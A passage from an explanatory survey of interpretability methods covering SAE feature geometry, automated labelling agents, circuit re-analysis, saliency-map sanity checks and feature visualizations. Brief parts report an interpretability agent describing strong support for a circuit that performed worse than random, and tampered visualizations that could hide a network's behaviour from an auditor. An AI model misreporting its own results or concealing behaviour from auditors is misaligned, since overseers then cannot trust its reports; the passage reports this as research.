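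A program first grouped SAE features whose decoder directions were similar, then rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. The researchers plotted the results using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and looked for familiar shapes. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week in order around a circle, and similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

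The circles were clearest when plotted on the second and third principal components, because the first usually reflected how strong the activation was.

The team also turned the definition into scores, which a program computed for all 1,000 groups. The main ranking placed the groups for weekdays, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th, which agrees well with visual inspection. But a researcher who read only the top twenty would have missed the months, and another ranking the team tried placed them 105th.

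Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The team then moved the model's position on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got only 8 of 49 right, about chance level.

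A further plot by the team misleadingly suggested that the circle represented continuous time, because the points for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" shifted towards the previous or the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times did shift the points in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

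They also used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The days lie in a ring, but the model behaves as if they were seven separate states, with no meaningful positions between them.

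### Seven correct labels and no circle

The weekday case shows a limit of the usual pipeline that better labels would not remove. If an SAE had exactly seven weekday features, one for each day, the explainer would receive texts containing "Monday" for the first feature and label it "Monday". It would do the same for the others, and all seven labels would get perfect scores.

Suppose the feature directions for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Rotating by two-sevenths of a turn takes Monday to Wednesday and Tuesday to Thursday, so a model can use that rotation to work out which day is two days from now.

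A second model could have Tuesday and Friday in swapped positions. Each feature would still activate on the same words with the same strength, so the explainer would get the same examples and write the same seven labels, and the scores wouldn't change. But two-sevenths of a turn would now take Tuesday to Sunday, and a model that relied on rotation would get the answer wrong. The two models differ only in the angles between features, which the explainer never receives.

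Giving the seven labels to another language model would not help much. It might well predict from the calendar that the days form a circle in order, but it would make the same prediction for both models in the example. The information is lost even though every label is correct. In real SAEs, Engels and colleagues expect a circle to be spread over many features, so a pipeline would produce more labels but no more information about how the features fit together.

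Bills and colleagues, who built the original pipeline, also did some looking outside that format. In their contribution notes, they credit Nick Cammarata with finding interesting connections between neurons and interesting pairs of neurons active on the same token. Leo Gao, who first noticed the overly broad labels, also discovered a "don't stop" neuron.

According to the same notes, Dan Mossing found many of the less trivial neurons, including ones for similes, by comparing neurons with token baselines, which predict a neuron's activation from individual tokens and ignore the context. When a baseline predicts poorly, the neuron may be responding to more than particular words. This calculation narrowed the model's neurons to a list worth reading. The notes are brief and don't compare how often each approach succeeded.

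### The curve behind line breaks

Predicting line breaks, which people can do by sight, provides a larger case of structure spread over many features. Emails and scanned books often have a maximum line length, so a model that predicts such text has to determine whether the next word will fit. It can't see the page, so it has to count characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A manifold here is a smooth shape, such as a curve, in the space of activations.

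The researchers first tried to train probes (simple predictors that read a quantity from activations) without looking at the model's features, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been probing for quantities the model did not represent cleanly. They then made an attribution graph, a map of which features raise or lower which others on a given prompt. The graph showed features for position in the line, line width and distance remaining. On one prompt, two position features were active on the last word, one for about 35 to 55 characters and the other for about 45 to 65.

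A program then averaged every feature's activation at each position in the line, and ten features stood out with smooth, overlapping ranges. The overlaps made the team suspect a curve, so they averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 characters and applied PCA. Six components captured 95% of the variation, and the plotted points formed a twisting curve, something like a helix. The plot came after the features and calculations, and it confirmed the curve the team already suspected.

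A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, and the inquiry could easily have ended there. The model represents the count along a curve, but that score is also compatible with a straight line. The curve is a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own dimension, which would take up too much room, and using a single dimension, which would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough.

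The team also trained 150 probes, one for each count, and drew a heatmap of how strongly each responded at each true count. They saw the expected bright diagonal and, on either side of it, two faint extra bands, which they describe as striking. A probe's response fell as the true count moved away from its own, then rose again. The team calls this ringing, and showed with a toy model that it follows from squeezing many directions into a few dimensions.

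Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing it from the activations had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. On a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they replaced the activation's position on the curve with the average for a different character count, and this changed whether the model broke the line. The geometry also explained a step that is hard to understand from a list of features. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current position to align it, at an offset, with the curve for the line width, so they respond strongly when the end of the line is a particular distance away.

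Ten good labels would have told a reader that the model tracks position, which is a large part of the finding, and the team started from those features. But the labels would have missed the rotation, which acts on the whole curve and is not a property of any single feature. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same representation in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They compared the position features with their automated descriptions to show where the descriptions fail.

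### Searching for geometry automatically

Automated pipelines don't have to label features one at a time. A program could examine groups of features instead, and the weekday search already did most of this. Even the order of the days can be checked without a plot. Gupta and colleagues had a program find the shortest closed route through the seven average activations, and the route visited the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 closed routes, so this is unlikely to happen by chance. The same test would distinguish the two invented models above.

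Work on such methods has grown quickly. Gupta and colleagues cite Modell and colleagues (2025), who formalised the idea of a representation manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who treat continuous shapes as a target for feature discovery. Tiblias and colleagues (2026) describe their method for analysing shapes as hypothesis-driven and supervised in their title, which suggests a person still proposes the structure to test. The shortest-route check has the same limitation, because someone has to pick out the seven days first.

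Engels and colleagues' scores come closer to an open search, since nobody has to specify a concept or even a circular shape in advance. But the team could not tell why it had not found more interpretable shapes. There may be few, the clustering may have missed some, or most may have more than the two dimensions that the scores covered. Some high-scoring groups may also have been real structures that the researchers failed to recognise, in which case the program had already found them and the limit was human interpretation.

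Finding a shape also does not establish its function. Gupta and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues (2026), in which circular arrangements arise from correlations in the training data, and Feucht and colleagues (2026), in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but does not use the circle to compute its answer. This objection applies equally to circles found by a program and by eye.

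The stronger argument for automating the search is the labor it requires. Gurnee and colleagues write that their geometric analysis took a lot of researcher time, and that it becomes difficult for concepts less tidy than a character count, where nobody knows in advance which quantity to average over. They would like methods that discover such shapes without supervision.

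## The case for automation: scale, consistency and knowledge

People will never have time to study most parts of a model as closely as Gurnee and colleagues studied the line-break curve. Supporters of automation argue that a pipeline can cover every feature, treat each one the same way, and draw on a language model trained on text about more subjects, in more languages, than any one person has read. They also argue that machine labels are now as good as human ones, and that the newest systems can find mistakes in published human work.

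### Reading time and cost

At five minutes per feature, a researcher would need 1,365 hours, or 34 weeks of full-time work, to inspect an SAE with 16,384 features. An SAE with 262,144 features would take 21,845 hours, or nearly eleven years. Manual studies usually sample about a hundred features, which would take a little over eight hours but cover only 0.6% of the smaller SAE and 0.04% of the larger.

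Each of these SAEs covers one layer of one model, and researchers often want several. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses five SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, each with about 262,000 features. Reading all the features at the same pace would take about 55 years.

A small random sample will still usually reveal common faults. If 5% of features share a fault, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only one feature in 10,000 has the fault, that chance falls to 1%, even though the larger SAE contains about 26 such features. A researcher who wants a particular rare feature, such as one that responds to questions about explosives, needs to search the whole SAE.

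Paulo and colleagues report a cost of $200 per million labels, so labelling the larger SAE would cost about $52. Scoring the labels costs more, because the scorer has to read many texts for each one. With 100 texts per feature and Meta's Llama 70B as the scorer, they estimate $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing, so computing both scores for the whole SAE would cost about $3,300. At $30 an hour, the eleven years of human reading would cost about $655,000.

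Systems that test and revise their labels are more expensive. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report $0.006 per feature with a cheap model, about 34 times the cost of a single attempt, and estimate $0.12 with a frontier model. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, spent between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Five minutes of a person's time costs $2.50 at the same wage, so at the top of that range the agent is no longer much cheaper.

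### Label quality since 2023

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, but it also named two ways to raise their scores. One was to use a more capable explainer. The other was to have GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, check how the neuron responded to them, and revise the label.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a small explainer model, with 8 billion parameters, and used it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's. In a small comparison by Parkhamchuk and Payne, experts' labels scored below machine labels.

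All three results depend on automated scores, so they show parity with people only if the scores reflect what people would call a good label. Paulo and colleagues checked this on 81 features by having people rate, from 1 to 4, how well each label fitted at least five texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are fairly strong, but many labels could still score well and be rated poorly by people.

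The explainer's breadth of knowledge is a separate advantage. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 labelled and scored 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B for about $50, $45 of it for scoring. Someone who reads only English could see that a feature's examples were all in Korean, but not that they were all, say, polite refusals. A research team could hire readers of each language, but would have to hire them again for each new model.

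### A score that predicts human answers

A program can also replace people in judging how understandable a unit is. In an early comparison, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found that metrics computed without people were unstable and did not reproduce the rankings of interpretability methods from experiments with people.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presented a score that did much better. It builds on an existing experiment in which participants see some images that strongly activate one unit of a vision network and others that barely activate it. They then see two new images, one from each extreme, and choose the one that should activate the unit more. This is easy if the unit responds to something recognisable, such as dogs' snouts. Otherwise, participants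 have to guess and are right half the time.

The machine version replaces the participant with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and whose developers tuned it on human judgements. Call the strongly activating new image q⁺ and the other q⁻, and call the two sets of examples E⁺ and E⁻. If s(q, E) is the average similarity of an image to a set, the program computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

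Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.4. Then D is (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.35 − 0.4) = 0.35. An S-shaped function converts D into a probability of choosing the correct image, which is 50% when D is zero and higher when D is positive. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 such choices. The team fitted only the steepness of the function to human answers, using 5% of the units.

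Earlier experiments had measured human performance on 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. The machine score correlated with those results at 0.80. Because 30 people's answers vary by chance, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. The team then used the score to predict results for units that nobody had tested. They took the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and ran the experiment with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

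Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The human study of nine networks had cost at least $12,000, and they estimate that a human study of all these units would cost over a billion dollars. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The team also scored one network after each of 100 passes through its training data. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy rose. They guess that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. Finding a trend like this takes an automated measure, because a changing group of participants cannot repeat the same measurement many thousands of times under the same conditions.

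Human studies are still much smaller. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, needed more than 15,000 responses to compare six vision networks. They found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark they examined. That differs from the trend across 835 networks, but six networks are too few to overturn it, and the two studies measured interpretability differently.

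*Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the machine score to three language models and to recordings of 168 neurons in the brain, although Zimmermann and colleagues had checked the score against people only for vision networks.

Even where the score works, it replaces only a narrow kind of human answer, a choice between two images. Participants in the experiment aren't asked what the unit responds to, and they can't report anything odd. If a unit responded to the copyright tag in the horse photographs, the score might be high because the photographs all show horses, or low because the tag is too small to affect the similarity ratings, but nobody could learn about the tag from it in either case.

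### Agents that revise their labels

OpenAI's idea of testing labels against counterexamples has since led to research on interpretability agents. Supporters of this approach often criticise the standard pipeline harshly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) attributes widespread hallucination and over-generalisation to methods that write a label without feedback. *SAGE* (2025) and *NeuronScope* (2026) propose rounds of testing and revision, partly because a single label often fails to cover a unit that responds to several unrelated patterns.

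In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents form hypotheses about a feature, write new texts to test them, and use the resulting activations to improve the label. On SAE features that are hard to interpret, this method had 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing ones. The agents also explained some features that the researchers had at first found opaque, including one active on tokens representing conceptual parallelism.

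That example counts against the view that human inspection is indispensable, since people had looked and the agent found the pattern. But the researchers were relying on first impressions, while the agent ran several rounds of experiments. A person with the same tools and as many attempts might have found the pattern too. The researchers attribute their failure to having made only one attempt, and suggest that many features thought to be uninterpretable could be explained through repeated testing.

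The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando writes 12 texts that should activate a feature if its label is right and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model, ranks the competing labels on seven metrics, and revises the label where it scored worst. One feature's original label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", and the revised labels added that the text was informal French. A person reading the examples would hardly have left out the French, so the agent corrected the kind of mistake that people usually catch by looking.

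The overall results are less convincing than this example. The agent revised each label up to four times, using the same language model that wrote the original. A revised label ranked first for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. If the original and its four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando nevertheless regard the results as a consistent improvement. For Gemini on one layer, the original ranked first 20.5% of the time and the four revisions 24.5%, 17.5%, 17.5% and 20%, which is close to an even split. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, a revised label ranked first only 64% of the time, so revision may have made its labels worse.

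The ranking also looks noisy. Two of the revised labels for the French feature meant almost the same thing. On the texts written to test one of them, activations were 2.24 standard deviations higher in the activating set than in the control set. On the texts for the other label, they were 0.72 standard deviations lower. With so few test texts, the choice of texts can matter more than the wording of the label.

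The same system can also search for features by finding units whose activations differ between groups of prompts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried this on a small model trained on Python code, in which other researchers had taken about a day to find four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. The program found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one because it was searching for neurons that distinguish single from double quotes, and that neuron is active on both. It missed the other because that neuron works on a quantity the program did not measure. People still had to choose the 16 categories of code to compare, and that choice determined what the program could find.

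### Six published circuits, analysed again

Interpretability researchers also study circuits, which are groups of components that work together on a task. The components are usually attention heads and MLPs (the parts of a layer that contain its neurons). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce six published circuit analyses. In those analyses, experts had described what each component does and grouped components with the same role.

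Two of the analyses covered indirect object identification, each in a different model. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the other analyses, the model had to finish an acronym, give an end year later than a start year, recall the colour of an object, or track which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

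The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and analysed one component at a time. It could look up which tokens an attention head attended to and which next tokens a component's output favoured. It could also use activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt to see how the model's prediction changes. In each round, the agent studied the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and designed new experiments. To test a head that copies the recipient's name, it tried prompts with different verbs, a third person, and companies instead of people, and concluded that the head works specifically with human names.

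Across all runs the agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component analysis. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which expert description each machine description matched. In a one-shot version run for comparison, Claude received a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment and had to write a description straight away.

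Both versions were competitive with the experts, but neither consistently matched them. Letting the agent design experiments did not consistently improve on the one-shot version. Parkhamchuk and Payne similarly found that their agent performed about as well as the standard pipeline on SAE features.

Some disagreements came from problems with the published answers. Experts had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them.

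In the box-tracking task, experts had described 40 heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the correct object and copy it to the output, but this description hid large differences between the heads. When Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, 28 gave the correct object the most attention in fewer than half of the examples, and one did so in only 2%.

These cases are good evidence that automation can correct people, but people had to notice the disagreements and design the larger tests. Under the original scoring, the agent would have lost marks for not calling the head a previous-token head.

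### Memory, guessing and the swap test

A language model's broad knowledge helps it write labels, but also makes its performance on published problems hard to judge. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit in GPT-2, it listed the types of head, their locations and their roles without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit. Yet Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit.

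Claude did not recognise the box-tracking paper, but its guess about how such a circuit might work broadly matched the published account. Researchers have studied few circuits in detail, and these tend to contain similar parts, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right. A newer model may design better experiments, but its training data will probably also include more published circuit analyses.

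To see whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, the team mixed them with shuffled copies of themselves:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The parameter α sets how much the results are scrambled, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1. Accuracy on the indirect object task barely changed up to about α = 0.7 and then fell sharply, so memory alone cannot explain the performance. The flat stretch is harder to interpret because Claude may have been relying on memory or may have identified the true pattern despite the noise. Identifying it was possible because a head's true target recurs across prompts, while the shuffled values land somewhere different each time.

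Comparing final answers also ignores how a system reached them, and an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. In one case from *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an agent reported strong support for a circuit that performed worse than random.

Haklay and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend and, separately, the weights that determine what they write. After each swap, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, then averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

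They then used these distances to judge each way of grouping the heads. A head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head behaves more like members of another group. The table gives the average score for each grouping. The machine columns give the mean over repeated runs, with the best run in brackets.

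| Task | Random | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

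The machine groupings were better than random, but on average the experts' groupings were as good or better in every task. This result is more damaging for automation than the comparison with published descriptions, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the right answer. The machine results also varied a great deal between runs. A pipeline can apply the same procedure every time and still produce different answers, so a single run doesn't show how consistent its results are.

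Repeating it takes few resources, however, and the swap test can help choose among the results. The agent's best grouping beat the experts' in three of the five tasks. In four tasks, groupings that scored higher on the swap test tended to agree more with the experts, while in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship. But the test scores only the grouping, so an agent that correctly grouped four heads but described their function wrongly would get the same score as one that described it correctly.

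## The case for controlled tests: when a convincing picture was wrong

A grouping of attention heads can fail the swap test even when its descriptions sound sensible. Some researchers want to test every claim about a network in a similar way. They don't count a person's impression or a model's score as evidence if it would have been the same had the claim been false.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a vivid picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network, and that people may unintentionally pick the pictures that suit them. They advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. They also show how to turn a vague claim into one that can fail. The claim that selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network can't be shown wrong, because "foundation" is undefined. A testable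 claim is that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop the more selective the neurons are.

Interpretations that seem obvious sometimes fail controlled tests. Radford and colleagues (2017) found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. But Leavitt and Morcos report that when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the neuron, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

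*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that apparently predicted the emotional content. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false positives.

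The paper repeats the exercise with Google's language model BERT after replacing its weights with random numbers. Some activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple predictor trained on the activations beat chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes such correlations, but it does not help when a result is well above chance yet no better than a random network would give. The paper says this has happened with saliency maps, probes and SAEs. To catch it, a researcher has to run the same method on a random network.

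### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) ran this control on the saliency maps of image classifiers. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is almost the same, but it sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, which makes the pictures cleaner and more attractive. GradCAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer.

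One of the networks was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The test gradually destroys what the network has learned.

1. Compute a map for a photograph, such as one of a junco (a small bird), with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
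4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with several similarity scores.

A map that helps someone debug a network must depend on the network's weights, so it should change when they do. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same throughout, as did maps that combine guided backpropagation with GradCAM. Someone looking at these unchanged maps would have seen a crisp outline of a junco, with no sign that the network could no longer recognise one.

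Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled the training labels instead of the weights, so that a handwritten 0 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the scrambled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. The guided backpropagation map for a 0 changed, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The team gives a medical example. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses at random, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

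An edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in an image, produced strikingly similar pictures without using a network. A one-layer network shows why. Suppose it slides a single 3 × 3 filter across a photograph, and each position is "on" if the filter's output there is positive. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine positions around it are on. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of even sky, so the map is flat there, but it changes at the edge of a wing, so the edge shows up even if the filter is random. The team suggests that something similar may happen in deeper networks. People also expect a classifier to use edges, so they readily accept the picture as an explanation.

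### Was the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures had confounded the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, and ImageNet photographs often show a single centred object. A random network may well respond to whatever is in the picture, and its map would then highlight the digit. A correct map for the trained network would also highlight the digit, so the two maps would agree because of the picture rather than a flaw in the saliency method.

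They therefore built tasks in which a correct map would differ from one that highlights whatever stands out in the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on whole digits. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the group of classes that included espresso. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both halves.

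This narrows the original finding without overturning it. The junco map was still the same with random weights, so it could not have revealed what the network had learned. But guided backpropagation does respond to the network on some tasks, so calling it independent of the model was too strong. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they worry that once the tasks are fair, most methods will pass and the test will no longer separate good methods from bad ones.

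In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found a fault in how the randomisation test is scored. The team includes Montavon, who helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to discover the horse watermark. That method and guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test, but they beat the gradient when the team covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured how well the maps predicted the change in the network's output.

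The usual similarity score for two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together) and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Identical maps have a covariance of 1, so the factor is 2.01/2.01 = 1. Two maps of unrelated static have a covariance of 0, so it is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew static would therefore pass with nearly the best possible score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may account for part of their success.

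Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top layers leaves much of a network unchanged. In one classifier, the lower layers barely responded to smooth surfaces such as a lake. Later layers, random or trained, can't make much use of what the lower layers did not pick up, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. This is a good reason to expect some similarity between maps when part of the network is random, but a weaker defence of maps that stay the same after every layer has been randomised.

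Researchers still routinely use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports correlations below 0.5 between original and randomised maps as a sign that its maps depend on the model. Given the problem with static, a low correlation can show only that the maps changed, and a researcher needs other evidence that the original maps were informative.

### One neuron, three concepts

A second dataset can also serve as a control. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) began with the usual method of reading the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 Quora questions, the top examples for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top examples began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot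 ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top examples from a sample of novels, people took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set suggests a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated.

To see how often this happens, the team had annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random ones, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But the patterns changed from one dataset to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct ones. The team also tested random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. These gave patterns in 82% of sets, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special.

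An invented example shows how a convincing picture can be wrong. Each sentence is a point on a map. Its distance east represents the neuron's activation, and its north-south position represents everything else in the model's representation of the sentence.

| Sentences about | Dataset | East (activation) | North |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song meanings | Quora | 5 | 8 |
| Programming | Quora | 2 | 9 |
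| Relationship advice | Quora | 1 | 7 |
| Dated events | Wikipedia | 5 | −8 |
| Census figures | Wikipedia | 2 | −7 |
| Chemistry | Wikipedia | 1 | −9 |

On the map, Quora sentences lie in the north and Wikipedia sentences in the south, with sentences on the same subject close together. The easternmost Quora sentences are all about songs, and the easternmost Wikipedia sentences all describe dated events. The two groups activate the neuron equally, though they are 16 units apart from north to south. The neuron measures only how far east a sentence lies, so whichever cluster happens to be at a dataset's eastern edge looks like the neuron's meaning. A westward direction would pick out relationship advice and chemistry, which look just as coherent.

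BERT's real representations fit this picture, even though they have 768 dimensions. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, and top examples with a shared pattern tended to come from the same neighbourhood. Pooling the datasets would not always have helped, because for most pairs of datasets the top ten activations did not overlap in strength, so the pooled top ten would all come from one dataset.

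Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame the annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so some patterns were probably imagined. The team did find evidence of directions that kept the same meaning in all four datasets it used, so the study doesn't rule out that neurons and directions have general meanings. But they argue that top examples are a poor way to identify such directions.

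An automated pipeline has the same weakness if it takes all its examples from one dataset. An explainer given the Quora sentences would label neuron 221 "questions about song meanings". Testing the label on more Quora sentences would not expose the mistake.

### Images made to excite a unit

A feature visualization is an image that a program makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise one unit's activation. These images often contain recognisable things such as eyes or feathers. They are appealing because they might isolate what causes a unit to respond. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit detects.

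Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to what the unit does. They altered a classifier so that its units treated synthetic images differently from photographs. They could then make the visualizations show anything they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In principle, someone could use the same method to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor.

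Most networks haven't been tampered with this way, so the team also tested an ordinary one, Inception-V1. If a visualization for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. The team scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Visualizations scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

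A visualization shows where a unit's activation is highest, which does not determine its value anywhere else. Two units could have identical visualizations because both reach their maximum on the same synthetic image and their minimum on another. Yet one could output 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for cars, while the other does the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem remains under fairly strong assumptions about the unit, so better pictures alone cannot guarantee reliability, though the images may still be informative in practice.

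Experiments with people suggest that synthetic feature visualizations are somewhat informative. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the two-photograph choice task that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later automated. With synthetic images as a guide, participants were right 82% of the time, well above chance. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, which were meant only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster and more confidently. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing units known for their clear visualizations made no significant difference.

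That task might favour photographs, because participants match photographs to photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task closer to what synthetic images are supposed to be good at, which is showing what causes a unit to activate. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a plain square in the average colour of the pixels it hid, and judged which copy still activated the unit strongly. They were right 60% of the time with no guide, about 67% with synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs and other guides. The two researchers who took part as expert participants also found no clear advantage for synthetic images.

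The 92% result supports reading top-activating examples, but the guides and the test photographs all came from ImageNet, so participants showed that they could predict a unit's behaviour within one dataset. The BERT study shows why this is a limit, since the song label for neuron 221 would also have worked within one dataset.

### Attention maps after shuffling

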